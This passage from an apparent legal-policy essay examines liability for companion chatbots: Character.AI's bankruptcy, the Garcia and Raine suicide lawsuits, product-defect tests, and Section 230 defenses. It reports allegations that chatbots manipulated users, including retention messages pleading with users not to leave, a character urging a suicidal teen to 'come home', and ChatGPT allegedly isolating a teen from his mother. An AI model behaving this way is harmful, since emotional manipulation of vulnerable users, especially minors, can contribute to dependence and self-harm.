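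Anyone with an open claim is in a weaker position, because a bankruptcy filing automatically freezes most lawsuits against the company. Character Technologies asked the court to restate that the freeze applies worldwide, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*. The company proposed to notify its past and present users through its blog and app, because it does not regard them as creditors. That argument concerns who must receive notice and does not settle whether a particular injured user has a valid claim. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the court would treat the lawsuits.

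The sale could also shield the platform's new owner from claims over past harm. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when its bid was $10 million plus some of the company's liabilities, goes further. It requires a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). If the judge approves a sale on those terms, an injured user could seek a share of the proceeds but could not pursue the new owner over earlier conversations. The parties reserved the right to amend the contract, so the final terms may differ.

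On October 14, a coalition of 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale should protect children and consumers (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). By then, only Kentucky had sued the company, in January. Other states had investigated and tried to negotiate terms, but the two sides "could not reach agreement" before the bankruptcy filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The freeze on lawsuits exempts governments enforcing safety and consumer laws, so a state can still seek an order against a harmful practice, but it has to collect any money through the bankruptcy.

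The states asked for nine conditions, including age checks that do not rely only on a declared birthdate, safeguards for users in crisis, and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the form of contract the company filed in early November contained none of them. The signed version added promises by Character Technologies about consent, age checks and minors, but those promises expire when the sale closes, and the buyer made no safety commitments of its own. The states filed a formal objection on November 20. By then, or soon after, 41 states and the District of Columbia had joined the effort, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

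The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The states had already warned that it had probably classified many minors as adults because it lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025.

Character.AI clearly could not have paid many large awards, but it is harder to say whether that made it careless. In 2025, while families were suing it, the company began to remove open-ended chat for users under 18. That is a costlier step than a judgment-proof company should take if it thinks only about damages, so Character.AI may have been more worried about regulators, bad publicity or finding a buyer.

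In the bankruptcy, the states complained that the restriction on minors was voluntary and that a purchaser could reverse it. A statute with the same restriction would have bound any new owner who offered the service, so the attorneys general would not have needed to ask a bankruptcy judge to preserve it.

### Insurance and richer backers

Liability insures victims, as Shavell observes in a later survey of accident law, so when a company cannot pay, its victims lose compensation as well as protection from harm. Liability insurance can restore some of both. An insurer that inspects a chatbot and charges less for a safer one makes the company pay for risk before anyone is hurt. But if the insurer cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, it charges them all the same price, and they have less reason to take care than they would without insurance.

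Companion AI is hard to insure well because there have been few claims, important settlements are secret, and the product can change completely within the policy year. A company with few assets also has little reason to buy full cover. In the example, the company with $5 million expects to lose $1.3 million a year without insurance. A policy that paid every successful claim would cost it at least $3 million a year, and the extra $1.7 million or more would protect other people.

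A legislature could make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. If the insurer charged $3 million without the safeguard and almost nothing with it, the company would install the $2 million safeguard. But if only 2% of claims succeeded, the premium would fall to about $1.2 million and the company would again leave it out. Compulsory insurance helps when companies cannot pay damages, but not when victims never sue.

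Another partial answer is to sue someone with more money than the company. In the Garcia case, the mother argued that one of Character.AI's co-founders controlled the company so completely that it was his alter ego (Capriel, 2025, *Character.AI Exec Can't Exit Teen's Suicide Suit, Mom Argues*). Courts rarely accept this argument, because one of the main purposes of forming a company is to protect its owners from its debts. Families also sued Google over its alleged role in the technology. Backers who expect to pay for injuries have a reason to supervise the companies they fund, but they may also stop funding harmless apps whose risks they cannot judge.

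The sale of Character.AI could recreate the problem. According to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026), the buyer is a company formed in November 2026 and wholly owned by a venture fund. Company law would normally protect the fund from claims against its subsidiary, so how much a future victim could collect depends largely on the subsidiary's money and insurance. A legislature could require companion services to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance, but this would keep some small developers out of the market.

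### Using both together

The main argument for combining liability and regulation is that they fail for different reasons. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), regulation falls short because the regulator does not know enough about each company's risk, and liability does because some companies avoid being sued or cannot pay. Neither is always better, and using both generally reduces risk more efficiently than relying on one.

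Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give uncertainty as a further reason to combine liability with regulation. A company that cannot predict how much care a court will demand may take too little. This is likely if verdicts are so unpredictable that extra care only slightly lowers the odds of losing. A regulation can rule out the most careless choices. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that it should require less than the ideal level of care, since the threat of lawsuits will push companies above the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that the argument needs a further assumption. It therefore does not prove that a combination is best for every risk.

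*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* makes a related argument about injuries that money cannot fully compensate, such as death, when potential victims can also affect their own exposure to harm. Both conditions apply to companion AI, since no award makes up for a child's death and users have some control over how long they talk, although retention messages are designed to weaken that control.

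For retention messages to minors, a combined approach might set a modest pass mark on a test of how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, and let families sue over conduct the test misses, such as a character that exploits months of stored confidences. The minimum would apply even if hardly anyone sued, and the risk of lawsuits would give companies with money to lose a reason to do more. Other companies would do only what the rule required, so if most companion apps turn out to be small and poorly funded, the legislature should set the minimum closer to the level of care it wants.

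## Bringing a product liability claim in the United States

An American family that sues over what a chatbot wrote has to show that the law treats the chatbot as a product, that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury. Moen's survey of court dockets, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), published by the app maker Veisund, found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of October 25, 2026. Judges had decided only which claims could go forward.

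Product liability is mostly state law, so the details vary. In most states a seller is strictly liable for injuries from a defective product, so it must pay even if it was careful. Families usually add a negligence claim, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care. That claim can continue even if a court rules that the chatbot is not a product.

### The allegations in Garcia

The one substantive ruling in Moen's survey is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She named Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and its parent company Alphabet, though she later dropped Alphabet. Judge Anne Conway was ruling on the defendants' request to dismiss the case, so she had to assume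 that Garcia's account was true, and no court has tested that account since.

Garcia alleged that Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and also to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. A human therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

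Some of the messages resemble retention messages. For example, one character asked Sewell to stay faithful and not to entertain the romantic interest of other women. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the character what it would say if he could come home right now. The character urged him to come home, and he died by suicide soon afterwards.

### Product or service

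The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product, which would have defeated the strict liability claims. Florida's courts follow a widely used statement of product liability law that gives examples of products, such as a car and a water heater, but doesn't define the term. Courts elsewhere have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. For example, they rejected claims over a stabbing blamed on a video game and a suicide blamed on the *Dungeons & Dragons* books.

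Judge Conway relied partly on a Florida case about a Lyft driver who hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app had distracted him. The trial court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app and not any idea expressed in it. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects she listed were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Garcia's complaints about sexual conversations and remarks on suicide concerned the app's content.

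This line is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a ride-hailing app. In the order, Judge Conway counted human mannerisms as design, yet a mannerism such as "Uhm" exists only in the chatbot's words. She also reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken broadly, that reasoning would turn nearly every complaint about content into a complaint about design, since a chatbot's design makes possible everything it says. A narrower reading seems more workable, in which a general tendency that the company trained into the model or failed to train out is design, while a single sentence is expression.

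The table applies the narrower reading. Judge Conway named the first three items herself, and the last two are extrapolations.

| Complaint | Side of the line | A safer design the family could propose |
|---|---|---|
| The app accepts any stated age | App | Age assurance at sign-up |
| Users cannot report or exclude indecent content | App | A report button and a content setting |
| Characters imitate human mannerisms | App, though the mannerisms are words | A plainer style for minors |
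| Characters regularly answer a goodbye with a plea to stay | Probably app, if training or instructions produced the habit | Training on replies that accept the goodbye |
| One character once begged one user to stay | Probably expression | Hard to identify from one reply |

Other courts have faced a similar question about social media and disagreed on whether it is a product. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were not products, but she let negligence claims proceed. A federal judge in Northern California examined each feature separately and accepted that some could be products. The federal approach suits chatbots better because a limit on behavior also applies to a single feature.

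### Proving a design defect

American courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version the maker could have sold at an acceptable cost.

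A family's choice of state can matter a good deal. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectation test and declined to require proof of an alternative design, which many other states require. California allows either the consumer-expectation test or a risk-utility test. Its risk-utility test is generous to plaintiffs because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury. But *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limits the consumer-expectation test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI or Character.AI could argue that the training of a language model is well outside that experience.

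The families in the Los Angeles litigation pleaded both theories. They said parents and children do not expect a social media app to be addictive, and they listed alternatives, including age verification, parental controls and default limits on the length and frequency of sessions. Garcia could have made the first argument quite forcefully, because a parent who sees a rating for ages 12 and over does not expect sexual role-play.

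The consumer expectations test is a weaker basis for a claim about retention messages. As people get used to clingy characters, they will come to expect them, and a manipulative design could pass the test because it is common. In the Harvard experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people did not hold the most effective tactic, the curiosity hook, against the company, and jurors might react the same way.

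The risk-utility test is more promising because Flourish, the wellness app in the Harvard audit, already offers an alternative design. The family would have difficulty proving the danger, though, because an extra minute or so per goodbye is not an injury. An expert would have to connect months of such messages to lost sleep, dependence or something worse.

A family does not need to explain why a language model produced particular words if it can show that a different training method or filter makes such words much rarer. This weakens a technical objection raised in National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), that the usual argument about feasible alternatives may not fit because nobody can trace a particular sentence from a language model to a particular line of programming.

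When a family has to prove that a safer design would have prevented a particular manipulative reply, the outcome depends on how much rarer the design makes such replies. Suppose a safer model cuts them from 37% of goodbyes to 1%, and never gives one where the old model would have answered well. The chance that it would have prevented any given manipulative reply is then about 97%, well above the civil standard of more likely than not. If the safer model only cuts the rate from 2% to 1%, the chance is exactly 50%, just short of the standard. Companies with fairly safe chatbots are therefore harder to sue over a single bad reply. This seems right, although a family whose child received hundreds of them could argue about the pattern.

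### Missing warnings

A product can also be defective because the maker failed to warn of a danger. The family must show that a warning would have made a difference, and under Florida law the claim fails if the person ignored the label or already knew the risk. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that Garcia had not described any habit of monitoring her son's technology or reading warnings. Judge Conway knew of no authority that required Garcia to plead such a habit. Garcia's statement that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers was enough at that stage.

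A failure-to-warn claim works better for parents than for users. A parent who reads that a companion can cause emotional dependence in children may delete it, while a 14-year-old who is already attached will probably keep using it. A notice saying only that the character is software would not warn anyone about dependence. Failure-to-warn claims also give companies an incentive to add warnings instead of changing the chatbot's behavior, so they would do little to stop a character from begging a child to stay.

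### Duty, causation and suicide

After proving a defect, the family must also show that the injury would not have happened without it and that the connection is close enough for the law to recognize. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks this connection. The main exceptions cover defendants who had custody of the person, such as hospitals and jails, and defendants whose wrongdoing caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse. California's courts accepted the second exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). Some courts now ask mainly whether the suicide was foreseeable.

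In *Garcia* the argument came up as a dispute over duty. Under Florida law, a defendant without custody or control ordinarily has no duty to prevent another person's suicide. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of her son and argued that their control over the app was enough, but she cited no authority for that. Judge Conway instead based the duty on Florida's rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they are in a position to control the risk. The judge found it sufficient that Garcia had alleged the defendants knew the dangers when they released the app.

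Besides establishing a duty, Garcia would have had to prove that the app caused Sewell's death, which would have been difficult for a jury to decide. The defense could have pointed to Sewell's diagnosis, his troubles at school and the loss of his phone. Garcia had the timestamped messages, including one from moments before his death, but Sewell's decline could have been a result of using the app or a reason he turned to it. The trials of companion chatbots described earlier cannot resolve this, because they did not measure suicide.

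Families have tried to use criminal statutes to counter the argument that a suicide was too remote a consequence of a company's conduct. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior*, four of the first eight suits against OpenAI in San Francisco's coordinated litigation rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A company that broke a law meant to prevent suicide can hardly make that argument. But the statute requires deliberate aid, and a company will say it never intended its model to give any.

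OpenAI makes a related argument in a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says that it could not have known what the gunman, a ChatGPT user, was planning and that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Suppliers, backers and founders

The first of Garcia's two theories against Google was that it made a component of Character.AI. In Florida, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product that became defective as a result. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claim proceed because Garcia alleged that the app's model was first built at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's specialized chips and cloud services. The court would not have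 accepted the claim if she had alleged only that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA, a conversational model whose design Google had made public.

Garcia's second theory was that Google aided and abetted the wrong, which requires actual knowledge and substantial help. She pointed to internal reports in which Google employees warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's text. Google had also refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety policies. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's model and rehired the founders. Google rejected the ruling and said that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

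Many companion apps run on models that other companies trained, so the component theory could apply to many suppliers besides Google. A developer that only publishes a model for anyone to download resembles the supplier in the version of the claim that Judge Conway would have rejected. A developer that adapts a model for a companion app and helps to run it is more likely to be held liable. A supplier could reduce this risk by refusing to serve companion apps for minors, or by using its contracts to limit how the apps behave. Such contracts might influence a small app more than a lawsuit would, because losing the model would shut the app down at once.

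The founders disputed the Florida court's jurisdiction over them. Judge Conway left the question open and gave Garcia time to gather evidence that the company was the founders' alter ego. The case settled before the court resolved the question.

### Terms of use, arbitration and misuse

A company can use its own terms as a defense, as OpenAI did in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his mother and helped him plan his death. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed misuse of the product. It said its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also said that Adam had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT,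 and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

Misuse is a weak defense when the maker could foresee it. A company that relies on stated ages can expect children to lie, and one that trains a model to listen sympathetically can expect suicidal people to confide in it. The referrals to help are a stronger defense for OpenAI, but plaintiffs can also use them against the company, because a jury may think a system is badly designed if it detects a crisis 100 times and continues the conversation each time.

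An arbitration clause could keep a case from reaching a jury. It sends disputes to a private arbitrator, usually in confidence, so other families and developers learn little from the outcome. A mother from Texas told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration under terms her son had accepted at 15. She said the terms limited the company's liability to $100, a figure the company disputed.

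Minors can usually cancel their contracts, but they may still have to go to arbitration. In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a federal appeals court left it to the arbitrator to decide whether a girl's age released her from her agreement with Snapchat. When a user has died, whether the family must arbitrate can depend on the state. Florida treats a wrongful-death claim as derived from the rights of the person who died, so that person's arbitration agreement can bind the family. California generally treats the claim as belonging to the relatives themselves. Caps on damages are easier to defeat than arbitration clauses, because courts rarely let a seller use standard terms to escape liability for physical injury to a consumer.

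### How Garcia ended

In May 2025, Judge Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the rest continue. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In July 2025, she refused to let the defendants appeal the ruling early, so no higher court has reviewed it. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it.

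The parties told the court on January 7, 2026, that they had agreed in principle to settle. The court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas also settled. Garcia and her co-plaintiff completed the process on October 15, three days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, by dismissing the case with prejudice, which means they cannot bring it again. Moen notes that the settlement terms do not appear on the docket.

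No judge or jury therefore decided whether Garcia's allegations were true, including her claims that Character.AI was defective and caused Sewell's death. Eric Goldman, a law professor and critic of lawsuits over online addiction, warned when the 2025 order came out that such early wins might offer plaintiffs "false hope" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). The settlement does not show whether he was right, because companies may settle even a weak claim to avoid a trial about a child's death.

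### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The most important pending cases concern a general assistant. In February 2026 a California judge grouped 12 suits against OpenAI under one trial judge in San Francisco Superior Court, as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also called JCCP 5431. Coordination keeps courts from deciding the same dispute many times, but it can delay the first family to sue. The Raines opposed it and OpenAI supported it. The order paused motions over evidence and the adequacy of the complaints until a trial judge took over.

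The lawyers who asked for coordination described ChatGPT in terms that would also fit a companion app. They allege that OpenAI fostered dependence through human mannerisms, constant availability, excessive agreement with the user, an insistence on prolonging conversations and a memory that stored intimate details. The allegation about prolonging conversations comes closest to a claim about retention messages. Five of the first eight suits involve deaths. The people who died were aged 16 to 48, and only two were minors, so a ruling for these families would also put pressure on companies to change how their chatbots treat adults.

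By December 1 the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, raised dark ideas that the boy had not asked about and romanticized death. The complaint shows how hard it will be to separate design from ideas. A claim that the philosophy was at fault looks like a claim about expression, which could also be made against a library, while a claim that the chatbot kept going after a child asked whether he should kill himself looks like one about a missing safeguard.

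National Law Review notes that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service". Whether it is a product remains a central dispute in the coordinated cases. Judge Kuhl's social media ruling gives OpenAI a helpful California precedent, though it does not bind other trial judges. The ruling also shows the limits of arguing that ChatGPT is a service, since the negligence claims in her court still went to a jury. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that nine states are also suing OpenAI, with a focus on allegedly false claims of safety.

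### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Jurors found that the companies had been negligent in designing or operating the platforms and had failed to warn of the dangers, and that this was a substantial factor in harming her. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. They assigned 70% of the responsibility for the compensation to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and with punitive damages Meta's share came to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million. Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal, and Meta also rejected the verdict.

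The verdict is the closest thing yet to a jury's judgment on harmful chatbot design. The jury accepted that features meant to hold a child's attention can injure the child, and it blamed the companies even though their lawyers pointed to other causes of the plaintiff's troubles. Families suing chatbot makers will have to persuade jurors of much the same thing.

But the verdict rested on negligence, because Judge Kuhl had already ruled that the platforms were not products. It does not show that a jury would find a chatbot defective under either of the two tests. The plaintiff was also alive to testify, so the jury did not have to decide whether a suicide broke the chain of causation. Families suing a chatbot's maker may have an easier case in one respect, since the maker cannot blame the harmful words on another user.

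The Los Angeles litigation has thousands of plaintiffs, and the March trial was a bellwether, a test case whose result helps both sides value the other claims. An award of $6 million matters little to Meta, but 1,000 similar awards would cost $6 billion. The later test cases ended without a verdict. Claims Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial* (2026) reports that one teenager dropped her suit in August before trial. In the next trial, Meta settled during jury selection and Snap settled a few days later, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

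### What the next developer learns

Developers can learn little from the March verdict about what they may build. The jury decided that the companies had been careless, but it did not specify which feature they had to remove or how long a child may safely scroll. A verdict applies a general duty of care to one set of past facts, and another jury could reach the opposite result on the same features.

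Outsiders learn even less from settlements. The families who settled with Character.AI may have obtained promises about the product, but any such promises are hidden from competitors and unenforceable by regulators. A Texas suit against the company asked for an injunction, a court order to change conduct, which could have stated a limit explicitly. The parties ended that case by agreement in October 2026 without a ruling on the merits.

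Judge Conway's list of alleged design defects is still the most useful guidance for developers, even though it comes from a preliminary order. A cautious company would check ages, add reporting tools, let users exclude sexual content and make characters' mannerisms less human for minors. It would also train its characters to let users leave without pleading with them to stay. No court has ordered a company to make that last change, but it costs little, and it would be very hard to defend to a jury a character that begged a tired child to keep talking.

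Congress could remove some of the uncertainty. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products throughout the United States, much as the EU's new product liability directive does for software. Injured people could sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings, and companies could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights. This would end the dispute over whether AI systems are products or services and weaken the contract defenses. However, families would still have to prove causation, and developers would still not know whether a chatbot's plea for a user to stay is a defect until a jury decided.

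## Getting past Section 230 and the First Amendment

A family can have a good claim that a chatbot was defective and still lose, because federal law gives the company two other defenses. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech, and it also applies to private lawsuits, because a court restricts speech when it awards damages for it. Companies can also raise both defenses against statutes, so a legislature that bans retention messages faces much the same obstacles as a parent who sues over one.

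### What Section 230 covers

Section 230's main sentence bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information, according to *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). Two parties can therefore both be content providers for the same sentence, and a company loses its protection if it is one of them.

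Two New York cases prompted Section 230, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because the company had almost no control over the newsletter's content. In 1995 a state court held Prodigy liable for a user's post because Prodigy removed some offensive posts. A company that moderated its message boards therefore risked more liability than one that ignored them, and Congress wanted to reverse that.

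A company claiming Section 230 protection must show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that another provider supplied that information. A chatbot company should easily meet the first requirement. The main dispute is over the third, because the defense fails if a chatbot's reply is the company's own information.

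Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws. Judge John Mendez relied on it when he ruled against a California law that required social media companies to remove users' election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. A state has more freedom to regulate what a company's own model writes than what its users post.

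### Who provides a chatbot's reply

Under the leading test, a website loses its Section 230 protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the content. The test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The site required people looking for a housemate to answer questions, such as what sex they were and whether they had children, by choosing from a menu. The court held that the site had helped develop the part of each profile that allegedly broke housing discrimination law, even though users chose the answers. The site kept its protection for a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked.

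A chatbot company contributes far more to the content than a website that gives users a menu of options. If a girl types "goodnight" and the character answers that it can't bear to be alone, the model has generated that plea in response to one harmless word.

The closest ruling on generated text is *Bouck v. Meta*, from March 2026. People who lost money on Chinese penny stocks sued over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers gave Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool a message to promote, and that the tool generated further text and images for the advertisements. Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court in Northern California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration, but wrote that the language it generated "is still the creation of Meta" (quoted on Eric Goldman's blog in *Section 230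 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026).

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a lawsuit over a similar scam. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that Meta had helped write them. In his view, Section 230 protects a company that promotes other people's words, but not one that adds its own.

*Bouck* is a modest precedent for families suing chatbot companies. It concerns advertisements, other judges need not follow it, and Seeborg was assuming that the allegations were true. In June he dismissed the case anyway. He reasoned that if Meta had itself made false statements that led people to buy shares, federal securities law barred those people from suing under state law. The argument that had overcome Section 230 therefore defeated the claim. Families suing a chatbot company run a similar risk, because the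 more strongly they argue that the chatbot's words are the company's own, the more those words look like speech that the First Amendment protects.

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a companion chatbot's replies. In August 2026, *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still called the statute's application to generative products "an issue of first impression", meaning one that no court has decided. Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, thought it far from certain that sexualized images of minors from Grok, the chatbot on X, would lead to the first ruling.

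According to AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, Character.AI relied on the First Amendment in *Garcia* and did not raise Section 230. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, found that many early disputes over conversational AI did not depend on Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, for example, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had made false statements about him. OpenAI won in 2025 under ordinary defamation law, partly because its warnings meant that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact.

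### The best case for immunity

Companies have been reluctant to argue that they are immune, but the argument is stronger than their reluctance suggests. Jess Miers, a lawyer then at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide", according to GZERO Media. Companion apps fit this description better than most products. A user chooses a character, may write its history and can steer the story for months. If an adult asks for a jealous lover and gets one, it seems odd to say the company supplied the jealousy.

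Courts also protect tools that treat all content alike. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied Section 230 to a site whose algorithm had connected a man with the person who sold him the heroin that killed him. A model that will play a saint or a villain on request could be a neutral tool in the same sense, and it learned to write from other people's text.

The purpose of Section 230 also supports the companies. Congress protected hosts because they could not check every message and might otherwise delete anything risky. A chatbot company cannot check every reply either. If it had to defend a lawsuit over each bad one, it might refuse to discuss abuse, sex or suicide with anyone, including adults who need to talk about them. Brown (2026) argues in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* that excluding generative AI from Section 230 could cut people off from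 useful tools.

This argument is strongest when the model repeats, translates or closely follows what a user gave it, and much weaker when the model adds something the user didn't ask for. The Daily Journal gives the example of *Wolf River*, in which a company alleges that Google's AI Overview included claims about it that existed nowhere else on the internet. A retention message is an even weaker case for immunity because the user has asked to leave and the message opposes her request. Companies also fine-tune their models and write standing instructions for them, so they are responsible "in part" for what the models habitually produce.

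Most judges would probably reject Section 230 immunity for an ordinary chatbot reply. Miers concedes that the argument for immunity would be hard to win in court. During the Supreme Court's 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 may not cover generated output, according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to distance AI companies from the defense at a Senate hearing the same year.

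Congress could settle the matter. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have withdrawn the protection from claims based on generative AI, but the Senate did not pass it. Repealing Section 230 altogether would be cruder, because companion apps would also lose protection for the user-written characters they host.

### Claims about design

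Even if courts extended Section 230 to chatbot replies, a family could sue over the app's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a high-speed car crash alleged that Snapchat's reward system and a filter that displayed the user's speed had encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because Snap could have made its product safer without changing anything its users posted.

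The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court went further on April 10, 2026. The state alleged that Instagram's notifications, endless scrolling, disappearing posts and unpredictable rewards caused compulsive use among children. Instagram turned on about 40 types of notification by default. Unlike Snapchat's speed filter, most of these features control how a platform publishes other people's posts, and Meta argued that Section 230 protects publishing decisions.

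The court disagreed. It held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if the claim concerns spreading information and blames that information's content for the harm. The state's claim was "indifferent" to what the posts contained. The court also allowed claims over Meta's own safety statements and weak age checks to proceed. In a footnote, it added that Meta itself appeared to be the provider of the notifications.

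A family could use this reasoning against a companion app that sends children notifications all night or accepts whatever age a user enters. A claim about a character's plea to stay is different because the harm comes from the words, so the claim depends on content. The family would need to show that the company provided the plea. The footnote on notifications helps with that, because when an app sends a user a message saying that her character misses her, no other user has written it.

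Courts elsewhere are divided. A New Mexico court ruled against Meta on similar grounds in August, but Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026) notes that many courts have not taken the Massachusetts view. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the Massachusetts decision for severely limiting, and perhaps eliminating, Section 230 in that state. In June, Meta asked the US Supreme Court for an extension of time, a request companies usually make before seeking review.

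On August 10, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defense. The ruling made the defense less valuable without deciding its scope. About 2,400 lawsuits over social media addiction could continue as a result, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Massachusetts court had allowed such an appeal under state procedure.

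Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that smaller services will have to pay for long lawsuits they should eventually win, and will remove users' speech to avoid them. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230 stories*, likewise treat ending bad cases early as the statute's main benefit. Their concern is reasonable for a small app that hosts thousands of user-written characters. However, the ruling governs appeals in federal court, so it does not control the San Francisco state court hearing the ChatGPT cases.

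### A character that one user wrote and another user met

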